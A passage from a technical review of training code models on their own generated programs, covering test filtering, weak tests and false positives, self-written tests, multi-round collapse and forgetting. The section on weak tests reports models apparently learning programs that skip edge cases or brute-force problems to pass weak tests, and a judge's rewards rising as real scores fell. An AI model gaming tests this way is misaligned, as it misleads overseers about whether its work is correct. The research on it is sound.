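| 25% | 1.89 |

In Zhou and colleagues' results, the gain is almost exactly proportional to the share of passing programs. These are averages over 23 training runs, so chance is a much smaller concern than in the SelfCodeAlign comparison. Failing responses gave well over half the gain in SelfCodeAlign, but they may have mainly taught a base model how to answer, which Zhou and colleagues' model had already learned.

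The same pattern held for a 14B model that wrote complete computer games. Training it on 67 of its own games that launched without errors raised its rate of error-free launches on new kinds of game from 8.8% to 13.6%. When a looser check was used to select the 67 games, 81% of them were broken, and the rate after training was almost unchanged at 8.6%.

Even so, reshaping could have helped a little in the APPS result, with the model's mistakes cancelling out the gain. Mistakes are more common in a set that contains only failing programs than in an unfiltered set.

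### What the tests add

Test filtering and token exclusion overlap. A program with a wrong token at a lock will usually fail, so filtering also removes many of the small slips that token exclusion prevents. They differ when the model's most probable choice is wrong, because token exclusion relies on the model's existing ranking, while tests add new information about which choices succeed. In the artificial example above, the most probable first token always leads to failure. Simple self-distillation raised that token's probability from 33% to 41%, whereas keeping only successful runs would reduce it to zero.

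Correctness may also matter more for a single attempt than for many. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) describes training a model on chains of its own solutions to make its output more varied. Filtering those solutions for correctness improved pass@1 on all three benchmarks but changed pass@k little at larger k. That comparison used one training run per version and did not keep the amount of training equal. Zhou and colleagues found a larger effect on repeated attempts. With eight attempts per problem, training on passing programs raised their model's coverage by 3.3 points, and training on failing ones lowered it by 3.2.

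No experiment here varied both the sampling settings and the filter. Doing so would take four training sets from the same instruction-tuned model:

| Sampling | Random programs | Passing programs |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, all tokens | Should change little | Effect of the tests |
| Higher temperature, improbable tokens excluded | Effect of reshaping | Effect of both |

All four sets would need to cover the same problems and contain the same number of programs, of similar length. The researchers would also need to choose the best test temperature for each model, including the original, on a separate set of problems. If passing programs had the same advantage over random ones in both rows, the two effects would be additive. If the advantage were much smaller in the second row, excluding improbable tokens would already prevent most of the mistakes that tests catch.

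## What happens when the tests pass wrong programs?

When tests are weak, wrong programs pass them and become training examples. The problem is worst on the hardest tasks. One careful experiment found that these false positives did almost no harm on short exercises, but another found a sudden loss of accuracy on contest problems. The risk is greater when a model writes its own tests, because the same misreading of the task can affect both the program and the tests.

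### Why hard problems suffer most

Let $c$ be the probability that a program sampled from the model is correct, and $f$ the probability that a wrong program passes the tests. If correct programs always pass, the correct share of the kept programs is

$$\frac{c}{c + f(1-c)}$$

The table gives this share for three values of $f$:

| Attempts that are correct | $f$ = 1% | $f$ = 5% | $f$ = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
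| 50% | 99% | 95% | 83% |
| 10% | 92% | 69% | 36% |
| 1% | 50% | 17% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 9% | 2% | 0.5% |

If a fraction $f$ of wrong programs pass the tests, passing multiplies the odds that a program is correct by $1/f$, which is 20 when $f$ is 5%. If the model solves a problem half the time, the odds go from 1:1 to 20:1. If it solves the problem 1% of the time, they go from 1:99 to 20:99, so most of the kept programs are wrong. For 90% of the kept programs to be correct at that 1% solve rate, the tests could pass only about 0.1% of wrong programs.

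A cap on the number of programs per problem makes this worse. In the earlier example, a model solves four problems 90%, 30%, 1% and 0% of the time, with 64 samples each. If 5% of wrong programs pass, about 10% of the pooled training set is wrong without a cap, compared with about 28% with a cap of ten programs per problem. The share rises because the cap removes mostly correct solutions to the easier problems. The problem that the model can't solve contributes about three programs, all wrong.

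However, weak tests don't necessarily make a model worse. A model that learned the filtered distribution perfectly would go from 10% correct to 69% in the table's middle column. The share of correct programs rises whenever they are more likely to pass than wrong ones. Filtering again with the same tests would not help, because the remaining wrong programs already pass them.

*HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi et al., 2025) reports that 60% of the programs that pass the tests in APPS are wrong. Singh et al. and Zhou et al. both filtered programs with APPS tests, so some of the programs they counted as correct were probably wrong. The share of wrong programs depends on the model and the problems, and it should be lower for the introductory problems that Singh et al. used.

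Some false positives are programs that are too slow. In one example from He and colleagues, the task is to add up the distances from every node of a tree to its root. A simple program that follows each path separately is fast enough on random trees, which tend to be shallow, so it passes random tests. It runs out of time only if the tree is one long chain.

To find such cases, He and colleagues had a language model describe flawed solutions and then write code to generate inputs that would make them fail. They ran up to eight human-written solutions on these inputs and used the outputs only if two solutions agreed on more than 90% of them. For programs written by Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, the new tests raised the share of accepted programs that were correct by 11 percentage points on average and by up to 40 points on harder problems. This pattern matches the calculation's prediction. Because the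 expected outputs come from human-written solutions, a self-generated training set can depend on human code through its tests.

### A controlled comparison of weak and strong tests

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested whether the false positives in a real set of tests harm training. Zhang preregistered the main comparisons, which means fixing the hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data. The experiment used reinforcement learning with GRPO, which compares the rewards of several programs that the model writes for the same task. The advantage of program $i$ is

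$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

where $r_i$ is 1 if the program passes and 0 if it fails, $\bar r$ is the average reward in the group and $s$ is the standard deviation. Training makes programs with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable. If one correct program and one false positive pass in a group of eight, both have an advantage of 1.73, so training treats them in the same way.

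Zhang trained two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 MBPP tasks for 400 steps, with five random seeds. Zhang used MBPP's original tests to compute rewards for one version and the much larger set of extra tests from MBPP+ for the other. The training was otherwise the same. Zhang then used the extra tests to score both versions on 128 other MBPP tasks and on HumanEval+.

The version with the original tests earned 8.37 points more reward during training, but on the new tasks the version with the extra tests scored 0.20 points higher (90% confidence interval −0.42 to 0.74). The weak tests therefore lowered the score by less than the 1.5 points that Zhang had set as the limit for a harmless effect. Both versions had improved by only 1.6 to 2.9 points, though, so there was little improvement to lose.

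About 15% of the rewarded programs were false positives, which here means they passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. Zhang examined all 2,821 and confirmed that 48% were wrong. Many of the others had failed because of faulty extra tests, invalid inputs or time limits.

The false positives came mostly from a minority of tasks, which Zhang could identify before training. Zhang drew 16 programs per task from the original model and flagged any task where a program passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. During training, 46% of the rewarded programs on the 77 flagged tasks were false positives, compared with 2% on the other 173. A developer could remove about half of all the false positives by repairing the tests for just 18 tasks before training.

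Zhang repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B and Llama 3.2 1B. Across the three models, in 11.9% to 13.9% of the groups with at least one passing program, every passing program was a false positive. In those groups, training reinforced only programs that failed the extra tests.

The models don't seem to have learned new errors. Training apparently selected errors that they already made. The share of false positives was at its long-run level from the first steps. For 9 of the 11 recurrent errors Zhang examined, the wrong output was at least as common among the untrained model's false positives as among the trained model's. On the task with the most persistent errors, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different, so the model had not settled on a single trick.

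Zhang had not preregistered this explanation or the count of groups. But a preregistered extension to 800 steps, with the two additional models, also found no growth in false positives. This is fairly strong evidence against growth for DeepSeek-Coder, but the Llama runs would probably have missed a rise of four points.

These results may not fully apply to SFT on filtered programs. In GRPO, the model also learns from failing programs, while in SFT it only imitates the programs in its training set. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, failing programs reduced the gain from SFT, but partly correct ones did less harm. False positives are probably at least as close to correct as those, so replacing a correct program with a false positive should do less harm than replacing it with a program that fails the tests.

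### Random errors and repeated errors

Weak tests did much more harm in an experiment with larger models and harder problems. In *AceReason-Nemotron*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train 7B and 14B reasoning models. To study false positives, they added contest problems from public training sets whose tests accepted some wrong solutions. Accuracy on the evaluation problems dropped suddenly about midway through training. They suspect that the model had learned to write programs that ignored unusual cases or used brute force and ran too slowly, and that the stronger evaluation tests rejected these programs.

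Chen and colleagues also studied false negatives, which are correct programs that fail the tests. To do this, they added problems whose tests they could not verify or whose official solution failed. Accuracy stopped improving early, perhaps because the model stopped using correct methods that had failed the tests. They don't report how common either kind of error was, and the added problems may have differed in other ways. Their experiments are evidence that bad tests can do serious harm, but they don't show how many bad tests it takes.

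In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) found much less harm when they introduced errors at random. They trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP with groups of 16 programs, and with probability $p$ they reversed every test result in a group. They measured the average share of tests passed on 90 other problems, with a small penalty for answers in the wrong format. Late in training, the score was within one point of the error-free result of 0.890 for $p$ up to 20%, and two points below it at 30%. The confidence interval at 20% includes a loss of nearly three points. At 40%, even the best score during training was eight points lower than without errors.

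The formula for the advantage explains why the model could still learn. Reversing all the results changes each reward from $r$ to $1-r$, which turns every advantage $A$ into $-A$. The average advantage is then

$$(1-p)A + p(-A) = (1-2p)A$$

At $p = 20\%$, the signal keeps its direction and 60% of its average strength. At 50%, only the format penalty remains. Reversing the results of individual programs instead of whole groups can change which programs look best, and it did somewhat more harm. At 10%, the best score was 0.864, compared with 0.891 for whole groups, but this comparison is based on few training runs.

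Plesner and colleagues drew new random errors each time, so the errors tended to average out. A weak test accepts the same wrong program every time. Suppose a model writes 100 different wrong programs equally often and 5% of them pass. With random errors, each wrong program earns a reward 5% of the time, much less often than a correct one, so training still favours correct programs. With a weak test, five of the wrong programs earn a reward every time, just as correct programs do, so no amount of training will favour correct programs over those five.

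Random and repeated test errors produce the same share of wrong programs in the training set after a single round of test filtering. But running the tests again removes most of the random errors and none of the repeated ones.

Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with language models that predicted whether a program would pass each test. These judges' errors are more likely to repeat because they depend on what the program looks like. The best score was 0.900 with real tests, 0.871 with a 30B judge, and 0.704 with a 4B judge. With the 4B judge, the score later fell while the judge's rewards kept rising. There was only one run per judge, but the gap between the 4B judge and real tests is large.

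The main results compare as follows:

| Source of the errors | Do the same errors repeat? | How common | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original MBPP tests | Yes | About 15% of rewarded programs | Loss below 1.5 points |
| Weak contest tests | Yes | Not reported | Sudden drop in accuracy |
| Faulty contest tests that may reject correct programs | Yes | Not reported | Early end to improvement |
| Random reversal | No | Up to 20% of groups | Loss of about one point or less |
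| Random reversal | No | 40% of groups | Best score 8 points lower |
| 4B model as judge | Mostly | Changed during training | Best score 20 points lower |

Random errors are easier to tolerate than repeated ones at the same rate. Zhang cites arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues that also support this. In those experiments, systematic false positives led to anything from an early plateau to complete collapse, and the pattern of errors mattered more than their overall rate.

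Weak tests were nearly harmless on MBPP but damaging on contest problems, and repetition doesn't explain the difference. One possible reason is that the contest errors share a strategy. A brute-force method can pass weak tests on many problems, so training rewards the same habit repeatedly. The wrong MBPP programs were more varied and mostly tied to particular tasks. The contest experiment also used larger models and may have had a higher share of false positives. Nobody has tested these explanations against each other.

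### When the model writes its own tests

Developers often have no tests for a new problem, so they ask the model to write them, as in the Code Llama and SelfCodeAlign recipes. *Learning to Solve and Verify* (Lin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) found that Llama 3.1 8B was worse at writing tests than at writing programs. It solved 38.6% of MBPP tasks, but the correct reference solution passed only 18.6% of the model's test sets. That share rose to 31.4% when the model reasoned before predicting each output and then took a majority vote over several predictions.

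Even these better tests worked poorly for choosing between programs. When Lin and colleagues used them to rank several sampled programs per task, the score was 35.0%, lower than the 38.6% for a single attempt. Part of the drop may come from the sampling, since the single attempts always used the most probable token.

Their method, Sol-Ver, trains a model to write both programs and tests. In each round, the model does the following:

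1. It writes several programs and a set of tests for each problem.
2. It trains on the programs and tests that agree with each other.
3. It trains to prefer programs that pass over programs that fail, and the agreed test outputs over its other predictions.

After three rounds, the model solved 41.0% of MBPP tasks, and its LiveCodeBench score had risen from 18.2% to 27.2%. Its tests improved too, but on LiveCodeBench they still accepted 18.6% of wrong programs, down from 20.8%. At that rate, if the model solves a problem 1% of the time, about 95% of the programs in the resulting training set would be wrong.

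The harm from a misreading shared by the program and its tests depends on how often the model makes it. Suppose that a model misreads a task with probability $m$, always in the same way, and makes no other mistakes. If it reads the task separately for the program and for the tests, the program passes only when the two readings agree. The correct share of the kept programs is then

$$\frac{(1-m)^2}{(1-m)^2 + m^2}$$

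If the model misreads the task 30% of the time, filtering programs with its own tests raises the correct share from 70% to 84%. If it misreads the task 90% of the time, filtering lowers the correct share from 10% to about 1%. So filtering reduces misreadings that the model makes less than half the time and increases those it makes more often.

Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju (2026), in *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?*, created such misreadings on purpose. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base to read "at most n" as "less than n" and to count from zero when asked for "the k-th smallest" number. The model then went through rounds of self-play, a kind of training in which it makes up its own tasks:

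1. It wrote a short task description and a program to carry it out.
2. The researchers ran the program to obtain an answer key.
3. The model saw only the description and the input, and predicted the output eight times.
4. If between one and seven predictions matched the key, the model trained on up to two of them.

The training tasks involved predicting outputs, not writing code, but the answer key served as the test. The model's own program for the key repeated the misreading on all 1,302 "at most" tasks that the researchers checked. After training, the model correctly answered no more than 3% of new questions that depended on the phrase. In other runs, a copy of the model without the planted misreadings wrote the program for the key, and the share of right answers rose to between 23% and 58% after three rounds.

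A correct answer key did not always stop the model from misreading questions. In one run, the copy's key for "the k-th smallest" was right on 395 of 428 tasks, but the model so rarely predicted the right answer that almost none of these tasks entered the training set. After six rounds, it still misread 96% of the questions. Test filtering also loses the hardest problems, because the model rarely solves them.

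The model also made some natural errors about Python, such as rounding 54.5 to 55, when Python gives 54. Running its own code reduced the rate of this error from about 61% to 4%. Running code can correct a model's errors about the programming language, but it cannot correct a misreading of the task if the program contains the same misreading.

Correcting the "at most" error introduced another error. Nearly every training task used a list that included the limit itself, and the model afterwards often counted the next larger number when the limit was missing. After three rounds, its count was too high in 18% to 38% of answers to such questions. Tests that only use lists containing the limit would not detect this error.

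Tests from an independent source should therefore be better evidence than the model's own. Chauhan and colleagues cite an experiment by Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis in which tests that a language model wrote after seeing the code caught 14% of the code's faults, while independently written tests caught more, but still only 25%.

### False positives from teachers and people

Wrong solutions from a teacher model or a person can also pass weak tests. A good teacher's main advantage is that it writes fewer wrong programs. Suppose a student solves a problem 1% of the time and a teacher solves it 50% of the time. If 5% of wrong programs pass the tests, 17% of the student's passing programs are correct, compared with 95% of the teacher's. Weak tests therefore strengthen the case for external data on problems the student rarely solves.

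The teacher's wrong programs may be harder to catch than the student's. In an exploratory experiment, Zhang asked strong models to judge programs without running them. DeepSeek-V4-Pro ranked a correct program above a wrong one that had passed the tests 89% of the time when a 1.5B model had written the programs, but only 62% of the time when it had written them itself. Guessing would give 50%. Another strong model, MiMo-v2.5-Pro, did about equally badly on DeepSeek's programs, so the difficulty probably came from the programs and not from a bias towards the judge's own work. Stronger models' errors may be harder to spot by reading, but Zhang did not measure whether their wrong programs also pass more tests.

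Human solutions need checking too. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) reran human solutions to 12,275 contest problems and added new tests. They then removed unreliable tests and solutions, as well as problems with few correct solutions or many false positives, which left 2,723 problems.

The source of an error may also affect what the student learns from it. The student already gives a fairly high probability to a false positive it generated, so training on it reinforces an existing error. A false positive from a teacher or a person may be improbable under the student, in which case training on it would change the student more and could introduce a new error. But an outside solution can also correct a misreading of the problem that the student's own programs would repeat.

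Errors from outside sources aren't completely independent, however. In the self-play experiment, the unplanted copy also counted from zero on 5% to 34% of the relevant tasks. Chauhan and colleagues cite evidence that language models from different families make correlated errors. Knight and Leveson found in 1986 that programs people had written independently failed together more often than chance would predict.

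None of these experiments measured whether a student's own false positives harm it more than someone else's do. The self-play experiment comes closest, but it varied only who wrote the answer key, and the student always trained on its own answers. A direct comparison would need equal numbers of false positives from the student, a teacher and people, all on the same problems.

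## What happens when a model trains on its own code for several rounds?

Code models get worse over several rounds if nothing checks whether their programs are correct. When real tests check the programs, most of the improvement comes in the first round, and later rounds can lower the score. The model's programs also tend to become more alike.

### How small losses build up

Model collapse is the decline of a model that trains repeatedly on generated data. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) traces it to three kinds of error that add up over the rounds: a finite sample misses rare outputs, the model may be unable to represent the data exactly, and training may not find the best fit.

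The list problem from the introduction shows the effect of finite samples. Suppose that 60% of a model's passing programs use a loop, 28% a comprehension and 12% the set operator. Each round draws ten passing programs, and the next model learns their proportions exactly. There is a 28% chance that none of the ten uses the set operator, in which case no later model will write it. Let $D_0$ be the probability that two sampled programs use different methods. With $n$ programs per round, its average after $t$ rounds is

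$$D_t = D_0\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^t$$

It starts at 0.55 and falls to 0.32 after five rounds and 0.19 after ten. Every program still passes, so the pass rate on this problem does not show the decline.

A low sampling temperature speeds this up. At 0.7, the loop's share reaches 99% in five rounds, even with unlimited samples.

Errors can build up in a similar way. If 10% of correct programs pick up a mistake in each round and nothing removes the mistakes, a model that starts out writing correct programs 50% of the time will do so about 30% of the time after five rounds. Tests can catch most of these mistakes, but they can't bring back a method that the model no longer uses.

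Researchers disagree about how serious model collapse is in practice. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving, and an argument that many of the catastrophic results depend on unrealistic experiments.

### Five rounds without tests

Song, Cai and Zhao (2026), in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, trained four open code models on their own programs for five rounds. Each round had three steps:

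1. The current model writes programs from a fixed pool of prompts.
2. A filter selects 5,000 of them.
3. The model trains on these for 3,000 steps.

They compared training without a filter to four kinds of filter:

- The compile filter keeps programs that Python can compile, which mostly means that their syntax is valid.
- The quality filter keeps programs that have at least 50 tokens and little repetition.
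- The perplexity filter keeps the quarter of the programs with the lowest perplexity under the model.
- The self-scoring filter asks the model to judge each program and keeps the quarter for which it most favours the word "good" over "bad".

The table shows HumanEval scores before training and after five rounds:

| Model | Before | No filter | Compile | Quality | Perplexity | Self-scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
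| SantaCoder 1.1B | 18.9% | 7.9% | 9.1% | 6.7% | 9.1% | 11.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 45.1% | 4.9% | 10.4% | 9.8% | 11.0% | 14.6% |
| StarCoder2 3B | 31.7% | 12.8% | 9.8% | 10.4% | 9.8% | 14.0% |
| Code Llama 7B | 32.8% | 17.7% | 18.9% | 12.2% | 16.5% | 18.3% |

Every model ended far below its starting score, with or without a filter. The losses were even larger on MBPP. Without a filter, Qwen2.5-Coder fell from 69.8% to 8.5% and Code Llama from 44.1% to 23.5%. Self-scoring gave three of the models their best final HumanEval score. On MBPP, however, StarCoder2 and Code Llama did better with no filter than with any of the four filters.

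None of the filters ran the programs against tests for the task. One version in a further experiment is labeled "execution-filtered", but it probably used the compile filter, since the acceptance rates match. The researchers' measure of execution also counted programs as successful if they stopped because a library was missing. Of 500 programs from the first round with the compile filter, 88.2% succeeded by this measure, but only 12.0% ran without an error.

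The experiment therefore shows that checking syntax is not enough to prevent a decline, but it does not show whether real tests would have prevented it. The quality filter could even remove good programs, since the programmer's short solution to the list problem has fewer than 50 tokens.

Accumulated errors can't fully explain the decline, because much of it came in the first round. Without a filter, Qwen2.5-Coder lost 16 of its 40 points on HumanEval and 39 of its 61 on MBPP in that round. The training itself may have harmed the model, for example by making it worse at responding to the benchmarks' prompts. Training on the same amount of human-written code would have tested this, but Song and colleagues did not include that comparison. Simple self-distillation also used unchecked programs, yet it improved all six models in its single round, so such data does not always cause immediate harm.

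The differences between filters are unreliable. Song and colleagues ran each setting once, and every HumanEval score is a multiple of 1/164, which suggests one attempt per problem instead of the 200 they describe. In another test, they randomly reversed 5% of the compile filter's decisions, and Qwen2.5-Coder kept 4% of its starting HumanEval score. When they reversed 20%, it kept 26%. More errors should not help, so the difference is probably due to variation between single runs. But the overall decline is far too large and consistent to be chance.

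Filters that rely on the model's own judgement can also stop working. Song and colleagues prove that if a model comes to give all its programs the same score, filtering by that score has no effect.

*Chasing Shadows* (2025) also found that generated code drifted over ten rounds in which each model trained on the previous model's output. The programs' perplexity under the original fine-tuned model and the spread of that perplexity both rose in every round. A loss of variety alone should make programs more predictable, so the later models were probably also accumulating errors or odd code.

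### A comparison with real text

In *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) ran the kind of control that the code experiment lacked, but on general text. They used two open language models, OLMo-2 7B and 13B. In each of three rounds, each model wrote a billion tokens and then continued its pretraining on them. It started each text with no prompt or with the first 3 or 64 tokens of a real document.

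After three rounds, the 7B model's average over six benchmarks fell from 59.9% to between 58.4% and 59.0%, and the 13B model's fell from 65.3% to between 63.1% and 63.6%. Both models also became worse at predicting their original training text. Filtering by perplexity for one round did not raise the 7B model's average above its starting score.

To check whether the training settings caused the drop in scores, Nakamura and colleagues trained the models on a billion tokens of real text instead. The 13B model scored 65.1% or 65.3%, depending on the text, compared with 64.5% after one round of training on its own output. The 7B model improved to at least 60.6% with real text. The self-generated text therefore caused most of the drop.

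The decline was also much slower than in the code experiment, at about one to two points over three rounds, so training on unchecked output doesn't always ruin a model within a few rounds. The code models may have declined faster partly because they trained on only 5,000 programs per round.

Nakamura and colleagues found no consistent link between the variety of the generated text and the benchmark scores. The quality of the text seemed to matter more. When GPT-4o compared the 7B model's unprompted text with the original training data, it chose the original 86% of the time in the first round and 98% in the third. But they measured variety by the average similarity between texts, which could miss the loss of rare kinds of text.

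### Several rounds with real tests

Singh and colleagues used real tests in every round with PaLM 2. Nearly all the gain on APPS came in the first round, and the second lowered the scores on both APPS and HumanEval, even though the models kept getting better at the training problems. The researchers suspect the models overfitted to the 2,342 training problems.

More rounds did help in mathematics, which had 7,500 training problems. PaLM 2-L scored 41.0% on MATH after two rounds and 41.9% after three. A single round with three times as many solutions per problem gave 40.3%. Extra samples from the original model therefore didn't help as much as extra rounds, though the differences are small and come from single runs.

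Li and colleagues trained smaller code models on their own code for three rounds, starting each round from the previous round's model. With ordinary test filtering, DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B's programs for the same MBPP problem were more alike in the third round than in the second. With Gibbs Fine-Tuning, in which the model also writes programs from varied descriptions, their similarity stayed about the same.

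One study compared two ways of choosing training programs from those that passed their tests. Favouring the most probable programs gave better scores in the early rounds, but favouring improbable ones was better from the third round on. This is some of the best evidence that losing variety eventually hurts a code model's accuracy, even when every training program passes its tests. However, it comes from one model and two benchmarks, one of which has only 90 test problems.

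### What happens to pass@k

Narrowing can lower pass@k without changing pass@1. Suppose a model has a pass rate of 10% on each of two problems. Ten attempts give it a 65% chance of solving each one. If training raises the pass rate to 20% on one problem and lowers it to zero on the other, average pass@1 is still 10%, but average pass@10 falls from 65% to 45%.

In 2023, Singh and colleagues found that fine-tuned PaLM 2-L had a higher pass@k than the original model at every $k$ they tested, although its lead was usually largest for a single attempt.

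More recent evidence on hard problems is less favourable. In *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training*, Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct for one round on contest problems it had solved at most twice in 64 attempts. They compared ordinary test filtering with two ways of getting more varied solutions. In one, the model lists several approaches to a problem. In the other, it draws up a tree of possible decisions and picks different paths through it. The model then writes a solution for each approach or path, and the training data pair each solution with only the original problem.

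The table shows scores on new problems that were equally hard for the original model. The first three columns of scores are for Cobalt, the source of the training problems, and the last is an average for LiveCodeBench and OJBench:

| Training data | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Pass@64 | Pass@64, other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5% | 3.6% | 21.9% | 5.2% |
| Ordinary filtering, 4 attempts per problem | 0.7% | 4.9% | 19.8% | 5.2% |
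| Ordinary filtering, 64 attempts | 1.0% | 6.3% | 21.5% | 6.5% |
| Tree of decisions, 4 attempts | 3.5% | 14.1% | 30.5% | 15.5% |
| List of approaches, 4 attempts | 4.1% | 14.3% | 30.2% | 17.5% |
| List of approaches, failing programs only | 3.3% | 12.5% | 29.1% | 14.8% |

Ordinary filtering raised pass@1 slightly but did not improve pass@64 on Cobalt. Both of the more varied training sets raised pass@64 by more than eight points. They also contained correct solutions to more problems. With four attempts each, the tree method solved 155 of 1,833 training problems, while ordinary sampling solved 42. But correctness can't explain most of the gain, because training only on failing programs from the list method worked nearly as well. That set was probably much larger than the set of passing programs, so the amount of training may have contributed.

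The tree method's advantage lasted through reinforcement learning. The model that had started with it then reached a pass@64 of 18.0% on the other benchmarks, compared with 10.9% for the model that had started with ordinary filtering and 11.4% for reinforcement learning without any earlier fine-tuning. The variety of an early training set can therefore affect how much a model improves later. However, when Gurung and colleagues repeated the experiment with a Nemotron model, all the starting points led to similar final scores, and the varied data only helped the model reach them faster.

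These results do not show how pass@k changes over many rounds of test filtering. Measuring pass@k after each round, on both easy and hard problems, would show whether ordinary filtering gradually narrows the range of problems a code model can solve.

### What separates improvement from decline

Tests give the model information that its own probabilities do not contain. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) studies this mathematically for linear regression, a much simpler kind of model. It finds that, under suitable conditions, a model can improve by training on its own verified predictions without more real answers.

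Wu and colleagues, who selected programs by agreement with other samples instead of by tests, also found no collapse in six rounds. Their 32B model rose from 78.0% to 82.3% on HumanEval+ in the first round and was at 82.3% again after the sixth. On LiveCodeBench it fell from 22.1% to 17.6% in the first round, then recovered to 22.9%. Selecting by agreement may have led to such different results from the compile filter because agreement depends on what programs do, while the compile filter checks little more than syntax.

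A model learns less from a fixed set of problems with each round. As its pass rates rise, the filtered programs it trains on become more like what it already writes, and it may learn the details of those particular problems instead of anything more general. This fits the results on APPS, where training scores rose while test scores fell. The better results on MATH also fit, but the two experiments differed in subject as well as in the number of problems. Some self-play methods for software agents avoid a fixed set by having the model invent new tasks.

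**Human data.** Song and colleagues cite a proof by Suresh and colleagues that keeping a fixed share of real data in every round limits how far a model can drift from the real distribution. The limit can still allow a large loss. Song and colleagues tried adding 250 fresh, verified examples (5%) to each round's 5,000. After five rounds, the model kept 18% of its starting score, compared with 25% with the same filter but no fresh examples. This single run does not show that the examples did harm, but such a small share clearly did not stop the decline. They did not test larger shares.

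Singh and colleagues usually restarted fine-tuning from the base model in each round, so only the generated programs passed from one round to the next. Using PaLM 2-S\*, they compared this with continuing from the last fine-tuned model. The two methods had similar scores on APPS, but the restarted model did much better on HumanEval, which it had not trained on.

Those programs can still lose variety. In *Break Step* (2026), language models with 1 to 4 billion parameters wrote general text, and a fresh copy of the base model was trained on 2,100 filtered samples in each round. The vocabulary became less varied, faster in some models than in others, though reusing the same random seed in every round may have made the loss worse. Restarting from the base model can bring back a lost way of writing a program only if fine-tuning preserves some of the base model's original behavior.

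## Which data source makes a model forget less?

On short Python exercises, two of three small models forgot far less after training on their own correct answers than after training on human-written ones. Taking smaller training steps removed much of the difference. In experiments outside code, training on a fixed set of the model's own answers still caused a lot of forgetting, and models forgot least when new answers were sampled throughout training.

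### Rephrasing the reference answers

Yang, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, suggested that models forget because the training answers are unlike their own. Their remedy was to have the model rewrite those answers first:

1. Show the model a task with its reference answer and ask it to write its own response, using the reference as a guide.
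2. Where possible, check the response. In mathematics, for example, it must reach the same final answer, and if it doesn't, the original answer stays in the training set.
3. Fine-tune the model on the task and the new response.

They tried this on Llama 2 7B Chat with several training sets. The table shows two of them: MagiCoder, which contains coding tasks, and OpenFunctions, which teaches a model to call software functions.

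| Training set | Answers | HumanEval | GSM8K (mathematics) | OpenFunctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 13.4% | 29.4% | 19.6% |
| MagiCoder | Original | 18.9% | 23.2% | 3.6% |
| MagiCoder | Rephrased | 18.3% | 24.9% | 8.0% |
| OpenFunctions | Original | 9.8% | 21.5% | 34.8% |
| OpenFunctions | Rephrased | 15.2% | 29.1% | 36.6% |

Rephrasing prevented nearly all the forgetting after training on OpenFunctions. It helped much less after training on code, when the model still lost more than half of its ability to call functions. Yang and colleagues also mixed original and rephrased answers in different proportions, and the model did better on mathematics, safety and general helpfulness as the share of rephrased answers rose.

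### Three sets of answers to MBPP

Wu and colleagues ran the closest test of this question on code. They fine-tuned models on MBPP with human solutions, the model's rephrasings of those solutions, or the model's own answers that passed the tests. For the last set, the model wrote 32 answers to each task and the researchers kept the passing answer with the lowest perplexity, which helps explain why that set's average perplexity was only 1.16.

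The four tasks used to measure forgetting were MATH, GSM8K, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and BIRD (database queries). The figures are relative changes, so a fall from 50% to 40% counts as −20%.

| Training answers | Perplexity under Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 8B, other tasks | Llama 3 8B, MBPP | Gemma 2 2B, other tasks | Gemma 2 2B, MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.83 | −34.7% | −2.2% | −38.2% | −21.8% |
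| Rephrased | 1.69 | −5.3% | −9.6% | −3.2% | −4.7% |
| Self-generated | 1.16 | +3.1% | +1.6% | −8.1% | +5.7% |

Training on human solutions caused by far the most forgetting in both models, and it even lowered the score on MBPP itself. Llama solved only 213 of the 374 training tasks, so its self-generated set lacked the harder ones. But that set still had 87% as many tokens as the human one, so training on less data is unlikely to explain the result.

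The reported 8.1% loss for Gemma after training on its own answers may be an overestimate. Most of it comes from an ARC score of 58.45%, which could be a copying error because it is identical to the original model's GSM8K score. In another run, where Gemma trained on its own correct answers, it scored 74.2% on ARC, almost the same as before training.

The pattern does not hold for every model. According to the published scores, training Mistral 7B on human solutions raised its average on the other tasks by 4.9%, while training it on its own answers lowered that average by 0.9%. Training on human solutions also improved Gemma 2 9B's overall performance on the other tasks by 4.7%.

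Correctness made little difference to forgetting. When every self-generated answer in the training set was wrong, Llama's MBPP score fell from 59.3% to 56.1%, but its GSM8K score rose from 72.6% to 77.0%. With correct answers, its GSM8K score rose to 77.3%. So correctness affected what the model learned about programming, while the familiar style of the answers protected its other abilities.

### Lost ability or a changed format?

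More than half of Llama's average drop in score with human solutions came from GSM8K, where its score fell from 72.6% to 18.5%. Answers on that test are supposed to give reasoning followed by four hash signs and a number, and the scoring program looks for the number after the signs. MBPP's reference solutions are code without the explanations that a chat model usually adds. A model that learns to answer this tersely may omit the reasoning or the hash signs.

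Wu and colleagues' results for Mistral include a clear case of this. After training on human solutions to MATH problems, the model's GSM8K score fell from 31.7% to exactly zero. Training on competition mathematics is unlikely to have removed the ability to solve every grade-school problem, so the model had probably stopped giving its answers in the required form.

A model that stops using a particular format is still worse for users who need it, but the format should be easier to restore than a lost ability. Training a model on its own programs can cause the same problem, as happened with Llama 3.1 8B after simple self-distillation.

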